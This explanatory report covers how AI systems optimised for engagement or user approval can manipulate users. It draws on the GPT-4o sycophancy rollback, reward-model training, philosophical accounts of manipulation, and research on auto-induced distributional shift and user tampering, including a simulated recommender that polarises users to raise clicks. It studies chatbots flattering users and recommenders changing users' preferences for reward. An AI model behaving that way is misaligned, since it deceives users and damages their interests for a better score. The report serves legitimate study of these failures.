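# Manipulation of users by AI systems optimised for engagement or preference satisfaction

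## What manipulation means and how systems learn from users' reactions

An AI system manipulates users when it influences them in a way that bypasses their judgement, typically because the influence is hidden or exploits a weakness. Feeds, chatbots, games and shopping assistants can all do this. The concern is greatest for systems that companies tune to users' reactions, such as clicks, ratings, purchases and return visits, because such a system can change what people want or believe even if nobody at the company planned it.

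Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is about to put his savings into a friend's restaurant and asks what it thinks, hoping to hear that the plan is good. The chatbot could point out that there is no lease yet and that he cannot afford to lose the money, or it could call the plan brave and well thought out. He would give the praise a thumbs up, and the warning a thumbs down or no rating at all. If the company uses these ratings in training, the next version of the chatbot will be slightly more likely to praise users' plans.

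In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. (Sycophancy is a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests.) Among other changes, the company had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the signals it trained on. It initially assessed that the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Before launch, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, though some expert testers thought it felt slightly off. OpenAI released the update on the basis of the users' response and withdrew it within days.

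### From a reaction to a training target

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees. It records what each person clicked, watched, bought or skipped, and uses that record to predict their reactions to items they have not yet seen. One common method predicts that a person will like what people with similar histories liked. Another predicts that they will like items similar to those they have already spent time on, and many services combine the two. Both methods produce a number for each item, such as a 4 per cent chance of a click or an expected fifty seconds of watching, and the feed shows the items with the highest numbers first. The system then adds the user's actual reaction to the record and uses it to correct later predictions. The company chooses which reaction to predict, and a feed ranked by expected clicks will show the same person different things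 from a feed ranked by expected watch time.

Chatbots need an extra step, because their replies do not exist until the model writes them. Developers collect human verdicts on replies, often by showing a person two and asking which is better, and train a second model, the reward model, to predict the verdict. In the usual form the reward model gives each reply a score r, and the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is

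1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be picked, while a reply that leads by two points should be picked about 88 times in 100. The scores have no other meaning, so a reply scores well if people like the raters would probably pick it, whether because it is right or because it sounds right. Chatbots often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) mentions as a possible explanation that authoritative wording persuades raters.

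Reinforcement learning puts the score to work. In OpenAI's description, the company gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them, and then adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely and poorly rated ones less so. The rating draws on several signals at once, among them correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and each has a weight. Much simplified, the total is

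reward = w₁ × correctness + w₂ × safety + w₃ × user approval.

As w₃ rises, giving up a little correctness for a little approval starts to increase the total reward. Developers can train a recommender in the same way, with the user as the environment, a recommendation as the action and a click or a return visit as the reward. They also choose how many future steps count, which is called the horizon. Carroll and colleagues remark that a recommender cannot make anyone addicted in a single step. Over many steps it might, and with a long horizon, doing so can earn it more reward.

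None of these signals directly measures whether the person is better off. If the man with the restaurant plan sends the chatbot nineteen messages and returns the next day, that is engagement, or measured use. His revealed preference, as economists call it, is what he chooses when he has alternatives, such as continuing to talk to the flattering chatbot when he could have rung an accountant. His stated preference is what he would tell someone who asked, and he would very likely say that he wants honest advice. His welfare is how his life goes, including whether he still has his savings in two years, and a log of the conversation can't show that. A thumbs up is hard to classify because it states an opinion, but only about one reply, in the moment, before he has found out whether the advice was any good.

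People's choices and their survey answers are both imperfect evidence of what they want. Survey answers tend to be what sounds creditable, so a service that gave people only what they claimed to want might serve them badly, which is a reason to trust their choices instead. But letting a video keep playing at one in the morning, when stopping it takes effort, is weak evidence of wanting to watch it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people about the use itself, for example how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and having the recommender take the answer into account. They concede that platforms have a direct conflict of interest with some of the answers. OpenAI attributed the fault in its GPT-4o update to roughly this problem. In its first statement, reproduced in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had concentrated on short-term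 feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Optimising hard for any proxy tends to make it a less accurate measure of what it stands for. When the proxy is a user's reaction, one way to raise it is to manipulate the user. Computer scientists call this feedback tampering. Carroll and colleagues quote a definition in which the system manipulates the user into giving "feedback that boosts agent reward but not user utility".

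### Threats, offers, persuasion and manipulation

Anyone who wants to influence people can change their options or change how they understand those options. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, illustrate this with a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She can argue that summer shoppers stay out longer, so late shifts will bring more commission. This is persuasion in the narrow sense, because she gives a reason that the staff can weigh and reject. She can offer overtime pay. She can threaten their jobs, which leaves them one acceptable option. Or she can manipulate them by saying they will lose their jobs when she has no power to dismiss anyone, so that they decide on a false picture of their options. Susser and colleagues also class the overtime pay as persuasion, since it is open and the staff can turn it down. This report treats offers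 as a separate category because software that hands out points, discounts and praise relies so heavily on them.

The line between an offer and a threat is hard to draw. Kiener's *Coercion*, a reference article on the philosophical debate, defines a threat as a proposal to make someone worse off if they do not comply and an offer as a proposal to make them better off. Both definitions need a baseline. Suppose the developer of a phone game has given a player a hundred coins every morning for a year, and now announces that the coins will continue only if she plays before nine. If the baseline is what normally happens, the announcement is a threat, because she will be worse off if she stays away. It is an offer if the baseline is what she is owed, which is no coins. Kiener traces these two baselines to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who let the recipient's preference between them settle the matter.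 The player prefers the old arrangement, so by Nozick's rule the announcement is a threat. That seems too strong a word when only a hundred coins are at stake, and critics have objected to giving the recipient's preference this role.

On some views, offers can also be coercive. Kiener reports one view on which an offer is coercive if the person making it actively keeps the other person from something better, as when someone offers a person badly paid work while preventing them from finding other work. An app might count as coercive on this view if it made it impossible for a user to move their photographs elsewhere, then offered to keep them for a fee.

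Given these definitions, a system that models its users' preferences should seldom need threats. To threaten someone, a system needs some harm to hold over them, and a video feed or a chatbot has few, because the user can close the window. A threat also works only if the person notices it, and people who notice one complain, press thumbs down or leave, all of which lower the score that training rewards. A failed offer does little damage by comparison. Threats are also used to make people do what they would rather not do, and a good model of preferences makes that less often necessary. A feed with a million videos doesn't need to force anyone to watch a particular one, because it can look for one that the person will watch gladly and show it when they are least likely to stop.

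AI systems seldom coerce users, but they sometimes can. Carroll and colleagues point out that coercion can appeal to whoever uses it because the results may be more certain. They add that a search engine has a kind of coercive power over people who depend on it, since it can leave out results that do not suit its objective. The argument that users can escape coercion by closing the window is weakest for services they rely on to reach friends, store photographs or earn an income.

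### What makes influence manipulative

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as "imposing a hidden or covert influence on another person's decision-making". Their example is a drinker who loves martinis but ought not to have one. If his friends parade martinis in front of him and he gives in, they have tempted him but not manipulated him, because he saw what they were doing and could take it into account. If other friends, knowing that he worries about his weight, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, they have manipulated him, even though he ends up doing what he himself thinks best. On this view, influence is manipulative when a person cannot see it well enough to treat it as one more consideration, whether or not it leads to a good outcome.

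Susser and colleagues apply the same test to the methods that the ride-hailing company Uber used on its drivers. A map that mixed current demand with predicted demand misled drivers, and Susser and colleagues call it clearly manipulative. Messages telling a driver that he was ten dollars short of some arbitrary total were pushy but open, so they do not count those as manipulative. They would if Uber timed the messages to the day a driver's bills were due without the driver being able to tell.

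Many philosophers think hiddenness is the wrong test for manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised March 2026) lists nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as everyday manipulation that the target can hardly fail to notice. Another view is that manipulation bypasses reason, but "bypassing" is hard to define. If it means what popular accounts of subliminal advertising describe, almost nothing qualifies, but if it means any influence that is not strictly rational, dressing up for a job interview and graphic warnings about smoking both qualify.

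Robert Noggle's approach avoids some of this by looking at how the influence affects the person's state of mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle argued in 1996 that beliefs, desires and emotions have standards, and that manipulating someone means trying to make their mental states fall short of those standards. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it does not suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less. This account handles trickery well but has trouble with nagging. In 2025 Noggle widened it to define manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the akratic choice, in which people act against their own better judgement. On this view, when the nagging works, it is because the parent gives in while still thinking the phone is a bad idea. The entry leaves open whether this will convince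 people.

The choice between these accounts matters for systems optimised for engagement, because a researcher who counts only hidden influence will find less manipulation in the same feed than one who counts induced mistakes. Suppose a user keeps scrolling past midnight, although she wants to stop and knows that the feed is there to keep her scrolling. On the hidden-influence view, she is openly tempted, like the man with the martinis, and so not manipulated, unless the feed has also learned something about her weak moments that she cannot see. On Noggle's later view, the feed manipulates her if it works by getting her to act against her own judgement, even if she knows about it. Something seems to have gone wrong in her case on either view.

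In Noggle's 1996 account, a manipulator tries to induce a state of mind that the manipulator regards as faulty. Other philosophers ask whether the state of mind really is faulty. A ranking algorithm presumably has no opinion about which states of mind are faulty, so only the second, objective test applies to it easily.

Recent work on chatbots tends to define manipulation by a hidden purpose rather than a hidden influence. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions towards an objective that is hidden from the user. This definition suits conversation, because a user can read every word of a chatbot's reply without knowing what the reply is meant to achieve.

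### Four tests, and the man with the restaurant plan

Carroll and colleagues set out four features that a definition of manipulation might draw on: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. They explain the difficulties with each but do not offer a definition.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises the reward, or lowers the loss, that the system receives during training. The restaurant case meets this definition because the man's approval is part of the reward, and praise lifts his mood and confidence, which makes him more likely to press thumbs up. An incentive is neither sufficient nor necessary for manipulation, because a system may never discover the behaviour that would raise its reward, and a system that acted at random could behave manipulatively without any incentive. Carroll and colleagues nonetheless expect training incentives to account for a significant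 portion of the manipulative behaviour that systems learn in practice.

In their sense, a system has intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. One proposal they review says that a system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe whether the result occurs, foresees that its action will bring it about, and benefits from it. The chatbot had alternatives, and its training rewarded the result. Whether it foresaw anything is hard to say without looking inside the model, and researchers' tools for doing that are limited. It is easier to test whether the system's behaviour adapts to keep its influence when circumstances change. A tester would need several conversations, keeping the restaurant plan the same and varying only the answer the man seems to want. If the chatbot's verdict changes to match, the flattery is not accidental.

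Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. The man knows that he is talking to software and can read everything it writes. He probably does not know that presses like his shaped the reply, and he takes it as an assessment of his plan when it is partly a way of winning approval. The influence is therefore covert in the way that matters, though less so than when a feed leaves things out. Covertness is hard to measure because asking people whether a system tried to influence them nudges them to say yes. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a paper on how European law should define AI manipulation, treats covertness as a good proxy but warns that relying on it backfires in some cases.

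Carroll and colleagues cite a definition under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. The chatbot's praise cost the man his savings if the restaurant fails and an honest answer would have stopped him from investing, but it did him no financial harm if he would have invested anyway. The comparison is harder for changes of belief or taste, since people change without any manipulation and many changes are good for them. Some researchers try to estimate how a person would have shifted without the recommender, but that could mean a feed in order of date, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. People left alone might also have become more polarised, so any answer involves a judgement about which changes are bad.

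The case has the incentive and most of the covertness. Establishing intent would require evidence from many conversations, and harm depends on what the man would otherwise have done. The training set-up therefore seems hazardous, but there doesn't seem to be enough evidence to call this single reply manipulative.

### Can something without intentions manipulate?

One objection is that manipulation requires a manipulator, and a chatbot does not intend to manipulate anyone. Susser and colleagues do require that someone intends the influence to be hidden. They reason that people expect to be unaware of some causes of their choices, but do not expect other people to be meddling in them.

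Yet the requirement that manipulation be intentional is doubtful even for human beings. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses a woman named Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives she thinks neglect her. She is trying to make them feel guilty, but she doesn't consciously intend to. The philosopher Marcia Baron thinks that wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it can be enough for manipulation. The entry also describes a hypothetical algorithm that tries out notifications and layouts and keeps whichever raise engagement. It could easily settle on ones that we would call manipulative if a person had picked them. One might say that manipulation needs no intent, or that the algorithm manipulates in a looser sense. Michael Klenk argues that manipulation consists in not caring whether one's influence gives people good reasons,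 which describes such an algorithm rather well. The designers might also be at fault for taking too little care.

The objection seems right about the word but little else. Flattery puts the man with the restaurant plan at just as much risk when nobody intended it. The thinner sense of intent, which *Strengthening the EU AI Act* also separates from human-like reasoning, is still useful because it distinguishes a systematic pattern from a fluke. A system that is merely exploring may do something manipulative once and never again. Carroll and colleagues stress that attributing intent to a system does not absolve its designers of responsibility. Manipulation also doesn't require a malicious instruction. Smith and colleagues note that training on people's preferences can inadvertently reward agreeable answers, in which case the source of the influence is especially hard for a user to recognise.

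### Influence that users welcome

The other objection is that the man pressed the button because he liked the reply. On this view, if people enjoy what a system does to them, no one else has the standing to call it manipulation.

A student who asks a tutoring program to get her to do more mathematics wants it to influence her, and a program that refused would be useless. Carroll and colleagues argue that influence people are aware of is persuasion if they meaningfully assent to it and coercion if they do not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and considers manipulation itself a pervasive and often benign part of human life, with romance as the main example.

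But liking the result of an influence is different from assenting to the influence, which requires being aware of it. The drinker whose friends posted the calorie articles was glad not to drink, but would still feel manipulated on learning why the friends had posted them. The entry gives a harder case, in which a friend manipulates a woman into keeping her own resolution to leave an abusive partner. Most people would forgive the friend, but it still seems that helping her honestly would have been better. This suggests that manipulation can be excused by a good outcome and still be manipulation.

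When a system learns from users' approval, its influence may itself produce that approval. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people, after a change has happened, whether they approve of it. This is better than not asking, but people whose tastes have shifted will answer according to their new tastes, so a system that is good at shifting tastes would receive high approval. Asking beforehand helps more. The student passes that test, but the man with the restaurant plan does not, because he asked what the chatbot thought of his plan and nobody asked him whether he would like an answer chosen partly for how it would make him feel.

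## Why maximising a person's responses can reward changing the person

A system scored on people's reactions can raise its score by getting better at finding what they already like, or by changing them so that they react more. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the second possibility well known with his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences*, reproduces the key passage. Russell argues that a social media algorithm that maximises click-through, the probability that a user clicks on an item in the feed, does better by making users more predictable than by just looking for items they like, because it can then keep supplying items they are likely to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.

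Suppose a woman reads a little of everything, so even the best guess about what to show her has a one in ten chance of a click. If months of using the feed turn her into someone who clicks on three in ten stories about immigration, the software can triple her clicks by showing her those stories, even though it has become no better at guessing. Nobody has to plan this, because according to Russell the algorithm learns to change its environment to get more reward. The bookseller Porchlight's page on *Human Compatible* quotes him describing that environment as "in this case, the user's mind". Each recommendation may have little effect, but Russell told the World Economic Forum (2022) that nudging somebody "hundreds of times a day for days on end" can change their beliefs and preferences a great deal.

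The argument requires that recommendations change people, that some of these changes make people click more, and that an algorithm can find those changes. A system that maximises clicks gains from users who predictably click on something it can recommend. Predictability alone is not enough, because a user who never clicks is also perfectly predictable. Russell also lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, a historical claim that would need evidence from real feeds.

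### When an algorithm changes its own data

Machine learning usually assumes that data keep coming from the same distribution whatever the algorithm does. A recommender breaks this assumption, because the recommendations people see can affect what they click later. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs. A feed may change its users' interests or which people use it. For example, inflammatory articles may drive away moderate readers and leave those who are easier to predict. Such shifts can be good, as when a collision alarm prompts drivers to avoid the crash it predicted.

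An incentive to cause a shift exists whenever the shift would improve the score, but a learning algorithm may be unable to detect it. An algorithm optimised only for the next click gets no feedback on how its recommendations affected the user, so Krueger and colleagues call the incentive hidden. They worry that a seemingly harmless engineering change could reveal it to the algorithm.

Krueger and colleagues built small tests for this. In one, a learner repeatedly chooses between defecting and cooperating, and its reward also depends on its previous choice. Defecting always adds half a point to the present reward but takes a full point off the next one. A learner that always defects therefore gets −½ per step, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The learners were set to count only the present reward, so a learner that works as intended should defect, and ordinary learners did. The researchers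 then added population-based training, a common tuning method that runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often cooperated. Each still counted only its present reward, but the selection step favoured those whose rewards were higher because they had cooperated earlier.

Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, failed even without selection in three of five runs, cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated just after cooperating, when rewards were higher, and therefore overestimated the reward from cooperating. Setting a learner's horizon to one step is apparently not enough to ensure that it acts short-sightedly.

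The same paper also simulates a simple news service. Showing a type of user an article raises that type's interest in the topic. It also raises or lowers their loyalty to the service, depending on how much the topic already interested them. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, and compared training with and without selection. Selection made the predictions accurate sooner. It also made interests drift further and the user base change faster, and the audience typically shrank to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate. Below that level, selection was associated with less drift than ordinary training, so a recommender may need to be fairly competent to exploit the incentive.

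They also tried moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that it doesn't benefit from the changes it has made. This largely fixed the problem in the small tests but did not work well in the news service.

The paper stresses that users in this toy world change because its designers wrote the rules that way. Its finding is that adding a selection step to the training method produced more change, even with the same users and the same measure of success. A company could therefore begin to reward influence over its users without anyone deciding to, just by changing how it tunes its software. Running several versions of a feed and keeping the one with the best monthly figures looks like a slow, manual form of the same selection.

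### A model in which the person can change

To say what is wrong with such a shift, one needs a way to record that a person judges the same thing differently before and after it. The usual mathematical description of step-by-step decisions, the Markov decision process, has no place for this, because it contains one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, propose an extension, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process. (Micah Carroll also led the 2023 paper on characterising manipulation, but this is a separate work.) It has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

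- S is the set of possible situations outside the person's head, such as which videos are available and what the log contains.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A single state θ covers whatever affects how they judge things, including beliefs and moods as well as preferences.
- A is the set of actions open to the system, such as the videos it could show next. One of them is doing nothing.
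- T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ) is the probability that action aₜ, taken in situation sₜ with the person in state θₜ, leads to situation sₜ₊₁ and cognitive state θₜ₊₁. This is where influence enters, since the action can affect the person's next state.
- R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) is the score that the person would give that step if they were in state θ.

There is one reward function for every θ, so the same step can have several scores. Somebody has to decide which of them counts. If each step counts as the person judges it at the time, the system maximises the expected value of

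U = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … , up to step H − 1,

where H is the horizon, the number of steps that count. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward. It sounds reasonable, because the person living through a moment seems the right judge of it. It is also roughly what a recommender maximises when it uses reinforcement learning on clicks, since each click comes from the user as she is when she clicks.

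In their main example, an AI system can either expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Exposure makes him a conspiracy theorist for the next step, and a step without exposure returns him to his natural state. In that state, Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. Bob starts in his natural state, so if the system exposes him at every step, the first exposure scores −100 and each later one scores 100.

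| Horizon H | Exposure at every step | Leaving Bob alone | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 | Leaving him alone |
| 2 | −100 + 100 = 0 | 20 | Leaving him alone |
| 3 | −100 + 200 = 100 | 30 | Exposure |
| 4 | −100 + 300 = 200 | 40 | Exposure |

Over H steps, exposure earns 100H − 200 and inaction earns 10H, so exposure earns more at every horizon of three steps or more. Bob objects strongly at the first step, but that response counts for only one step, and the responses of his changed self count for all the rest. In a real feed, the first step might well lose less reward than in this example. When a user ignores a video, a click-maximiser loses only the click it could have had from something else, unless the user is annoyed enough to leave.

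Changing Bob's scores would not settle the problem with real-time reward. If becoming a conspiracy theorist were really so terrible for him, he could score the first exposure far below −100, but the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores to compensate, and the adjustments would never end. The paper's appendix gives a clearer counterexample, in which both versions of a person prefer that the system do nothing. In the person's original state, inaction scores 5 and influence scores 0. After influence, each scores 20 points higher, so inaction scores 25 and influence 20. Over three steps, inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. Real-time reward therefore favours a course that neither version wants, because the influenced version gives higher scores. That seems to me a serious objection to adding up scores across different states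 of mind, and it applies directly to counting clicks, since some moods produce more clicks than others.

The appendix also contains a case mathematically identical to Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa. Her AI personal trainer can leave her there, which she scores at 10, or nudge her to exercise, which she scores at −100. Once energised, she scores nudges at 100 and wants them even for the times when she is tired. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but a rule based only on these numbers can't distinguish the two cases, so somebody has to judge which kinds of change are acceptable.

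### How far ahead the system counts

Bob's case suggests that long horizons are dangerous, and Carroll and colleagues prove a theorem to that effect. By their definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence if every best policy, or rule for choosing actions, makes the person's states develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing.

The theorem covers cases with finitely many situations and two cognitive states, the starting state θ₀ and a changed state θ′. Nothing happens by chance, one particular action causes the change, and there is no way back. Write r̄ for the average real-time reward per step over an unlimited run. Suppose that some policy π satisfies

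r̄(π, s′, θ′) − max r̄(π₀, s₀, θ₀) > ε,

where s′ is the situation just after the change, s₀ is the starting situation, ε is a positive number, and the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never change the person. Then, once the horizon is long enough, every policy that maximises real-time reward changes the person. In words, if the changed person can yield more per step than the unchanged person ever could, a system that looks far enough ahead will do best by making the change. The proof rests on the fact that the change takes a fixed number of steps and so has a fixed cost, while the advantage afterwards grows by more than ε with every step.

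The theorem doesn't quite apply to Bob because he recovers when the system leaves him alone. If he could not recover, the condition would easily hold, at 100 per step against 10. A feed that counts clicks could probably move at least some users into a state of mind in which they click more. But the theorem doesn't establish how long this would take to be worthwhile for the system, or whether a real system would discover how to do it.

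A system that looks only one step ahead can still mislead people, as clickbait shows. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a reader who trusts a site gives 3 points for an honest headline and 5 for a misleading one, and that a reader who has been fooled gives 1 point for any headline. A system that looks one step ahead picks the misleading headline. Over three steps, misleading a trusting reader at once earns 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, while three honest headlines earn 9. Two honest headlines followed by a misleading one earn 11, so a system that looks three steps ahead still misleads her, but later. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

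Lengthening the horizon therefore has several effects. It makes more kinds of influence possible, because some take many steps. It gives influence that lowers reward at first more time to make up the loss. It also includes delayed damage, which can make influence lower the total reward. One constructed example in the paper shows the last two effects in turn. Influence yields less reward than no influence at horizons up to 5, more from 6 to 15, and less again from 16. Carroll and colleagues warn that a company might lengthen the horizon to get rid of clickbait and so let the system learn to form addictive habits in users.

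It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. Suppose a video site predicts how long a user's whole session will last if it shows each candidate video, then picks the video with the highest prediction. YouTube worked roughly this way in 2016. Although this looks like a single-step choice, the length of the session also depends on what the site recommends later. Each time the company retrains the predictor on sessions that the latest version produced, the new predictions reflect that version's later choices, and the next version improves on them. If the predictions are accurate enough, this loop arrives at the same policy as full reinforcement learning over the session. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the effective horizon of such a recommender is the longest one in the metrics it predicts. They add that the effect may be weaker in practice because accurate predictions are hard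 to get, users and content keep changing, and sites filter and reorder recommendations afterwards. Still, the fact that a company doesn't use reinforcement learning doesn't show that its feed is harmless.

### Choosing whose judgement counts

Real-time reward scores each step by the person's current preferences, even after the system has changed them. An alternative is to score every step with R_θ₀, the original person's reward function. The system would then seem to gain nothing by changing anyone. This works for Bob in his natural state, where the best policy is to leave him alone.

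If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the best policy by those preferences is to expose him to conspiracy content at every step. If he comes to his senses, the system should influence him back, because his earlier self would consider that an improvement. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They give the example of a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and then keeps encouraging them when he might otherwise have begun to question them. Periodic retraining may not help, since a person the system has kept in one state may ask to stay there.

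Serving the original person can also mean changing them. The paper adapts the philosopher Derek Parfit's case of a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, although the life would make him miserable. A system that scores everything by his original ambition will push him into poetry. Once he is a poet, he hates it, rating it −10 points per step, but the system keeps encouraging him.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including two of their own. One of their two, ParetoUD (UD for "unambiguous desirability"), accepts a policy only if every version of the person that could come about rates it at least as highly as inaction. From the policies that pass, it picks one for which no other passing policy is rated higher by one version without being rated lower by another. If someone can't decide between becoming a cook and a teacher, and every possible version of them agrees that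 staying undecided is worst, encouraging either career passes the test.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Best policy for Bob | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step | Exposure, from horizon 3 | Rewards moving people into states that give higher scores |
| Final reward | The person at the end, judging every step | Exposure, even at horizon 1 | Earlier objections count for nothing |
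| Initial reward | The person at the start, judging every step | Inaction, but exposure if he starts out influenced | Locks people in, and can make their later selves miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Inaction | Gives up on improving on that natural course, and still pushes the poet into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, with a ban on altering their natural course | Inaction | Often leaves the system nothing useful to do |
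| Myopic reward | The person now, judging one step | Inaction while he is natural, exposure once he is influenced | Permits clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen state of mind, judging every step | Depends on the state chosen | Someone must choose the state, and the best policy may still move the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach, each with a veto | Inaction | Often permits only inaction |

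Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots resembles final reward, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them.

Every objective in the table either rewards some influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that a system following it would be useless. The examples are tiny and show only that each failure can occur. They also assume that we know exactly how every version of a person would judge everything, which nobody does. Carroll and colleagues think this assumption strengthens their case, because the difficulty remains even with perfect knowledge. I think they are right about the search for a single formula. The difficulty is less worrying for a product with a narrow purpose, because its designer can examine the particular changes it is likely to cause and decide which to allow. Carroll and colleagues also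 point out that people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

### User tampering

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) used a diagram and then a simulation to examine whether a learning algorithm would actually find such a strategy.

The diagram is a causal influence diagram, which draws arrows from causes to effects and marks which quantities the system chooses and which ones reward it. A simple version for a feed has the recommendation changing the log of clicks, and the log determining the reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that this version leaves something out. Imagine two students who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest and the other because his friends were in the photographs. Their logs are identical, but they will react differently to an article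 on national politics. The diagram therefore needs a node for the user's hidden interests, θ, with an arrow running from it to the next entry in the log. It also needs an arrow running into it from the previous recommendation, because what people read can change what interests them. This gives a second route to reward:

recommendation → later interests → later clicks → later reward.

Tampering is learnable, in their terms, if the system can gain expected reward by changing users' interests. A system exploits tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something it would not have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations had no effect on interests. Learnable tampering isn't always exploited, since a system may never discover this way of gaining reward.

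Researchers had already proposed remedies for a related problem, in which a system interferes with its own reward function. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most of these don't carry over to feeds, where the reward function stays the same (a click is always worth one point) and the user changes. Several of the remedies also require that the system's observations reveal nothing about the hidden quantity, but a recommender has to learn about its users' interests to be useful. One remedy that might carry over is to model the user's interests at the start and reward the system for the clicks that this model predicts. But a user who later took up politics of her own accord would still see very little of it, so the lock-in problem would remain. A related change to training would penalise shifts in the user's preferences.

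Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, each with a probability of clicking on articles from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source.

| Simulated user | Left-wing article | Centrist article | Right-wing article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

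An episode consists of 30 recommendations to one user, and each click earns one point. Later points count almost as much as earlier ones, with a discount factor of 0.999 per step. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, or the reverse, the program multiplies the user's probability of clicking on their own side's articles by a random factor that averages more than 1, up to a maximum probability of 0.75. This rule simplifies a finding by the sociologist Christopher Bail and colleagues that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The recommender's only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked on.

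Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a Q-learning system on these users and then ran it for 10,000 episodes with each of them. With left-wing users, it showed left-wing and centrist articles for roughly the first quarter of an episode, which allowed it to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, although these users seldom clicked on them. For the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which the users clicked on more often than before. It did the reverse with right-wing users. With the centrist, whose click probabilities it could not alter, it showed mostly centrist articles. The same pattern appeared with four users who were not included in its training.

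A rough calculation shows why this can increase total clicks. The second quarter is seven or eight recommendations. If they are all right-wing articles, the strong left user makes about two fewer clicks, because his chance of clicking each one is 0.1 instead of 0.4. If that raised his chance of clicking to the ceiling of 0.75, he would click about eleven of the last fifteen recommendations instead of six.

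Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommends at random for the first third of the episode and then sticks with whichever source has done best. It collected a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying because the learner kept arriving at the manipulative policy when retrained, even though a less manipulative one was almost as good. The result could also be good news, since it suggests that a company might give up the manipulation without losing many clicks. The comparison doesn't settle whether it could, because about a third of the random recommendations to a partisan user come from the opposing side and polarise the user by accident. A fairer comparison would be with the best policy that never recommends the opposing side to a partisan user.

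### What simulated users can and cannot show

Simulations can show that something is possible. Here, a standard algorithm with no instruction to polarise anyone and no model of opinion found a multi-stage strategy for polarising people because this increased its reward. Simulations also allow a test that is almost impossible with real people. The definition of exploiting tampering compares a system with one trained in a world where recommendations don't change people's interests, and researchers can switch that effect off and rerun everything else only in a simulation.

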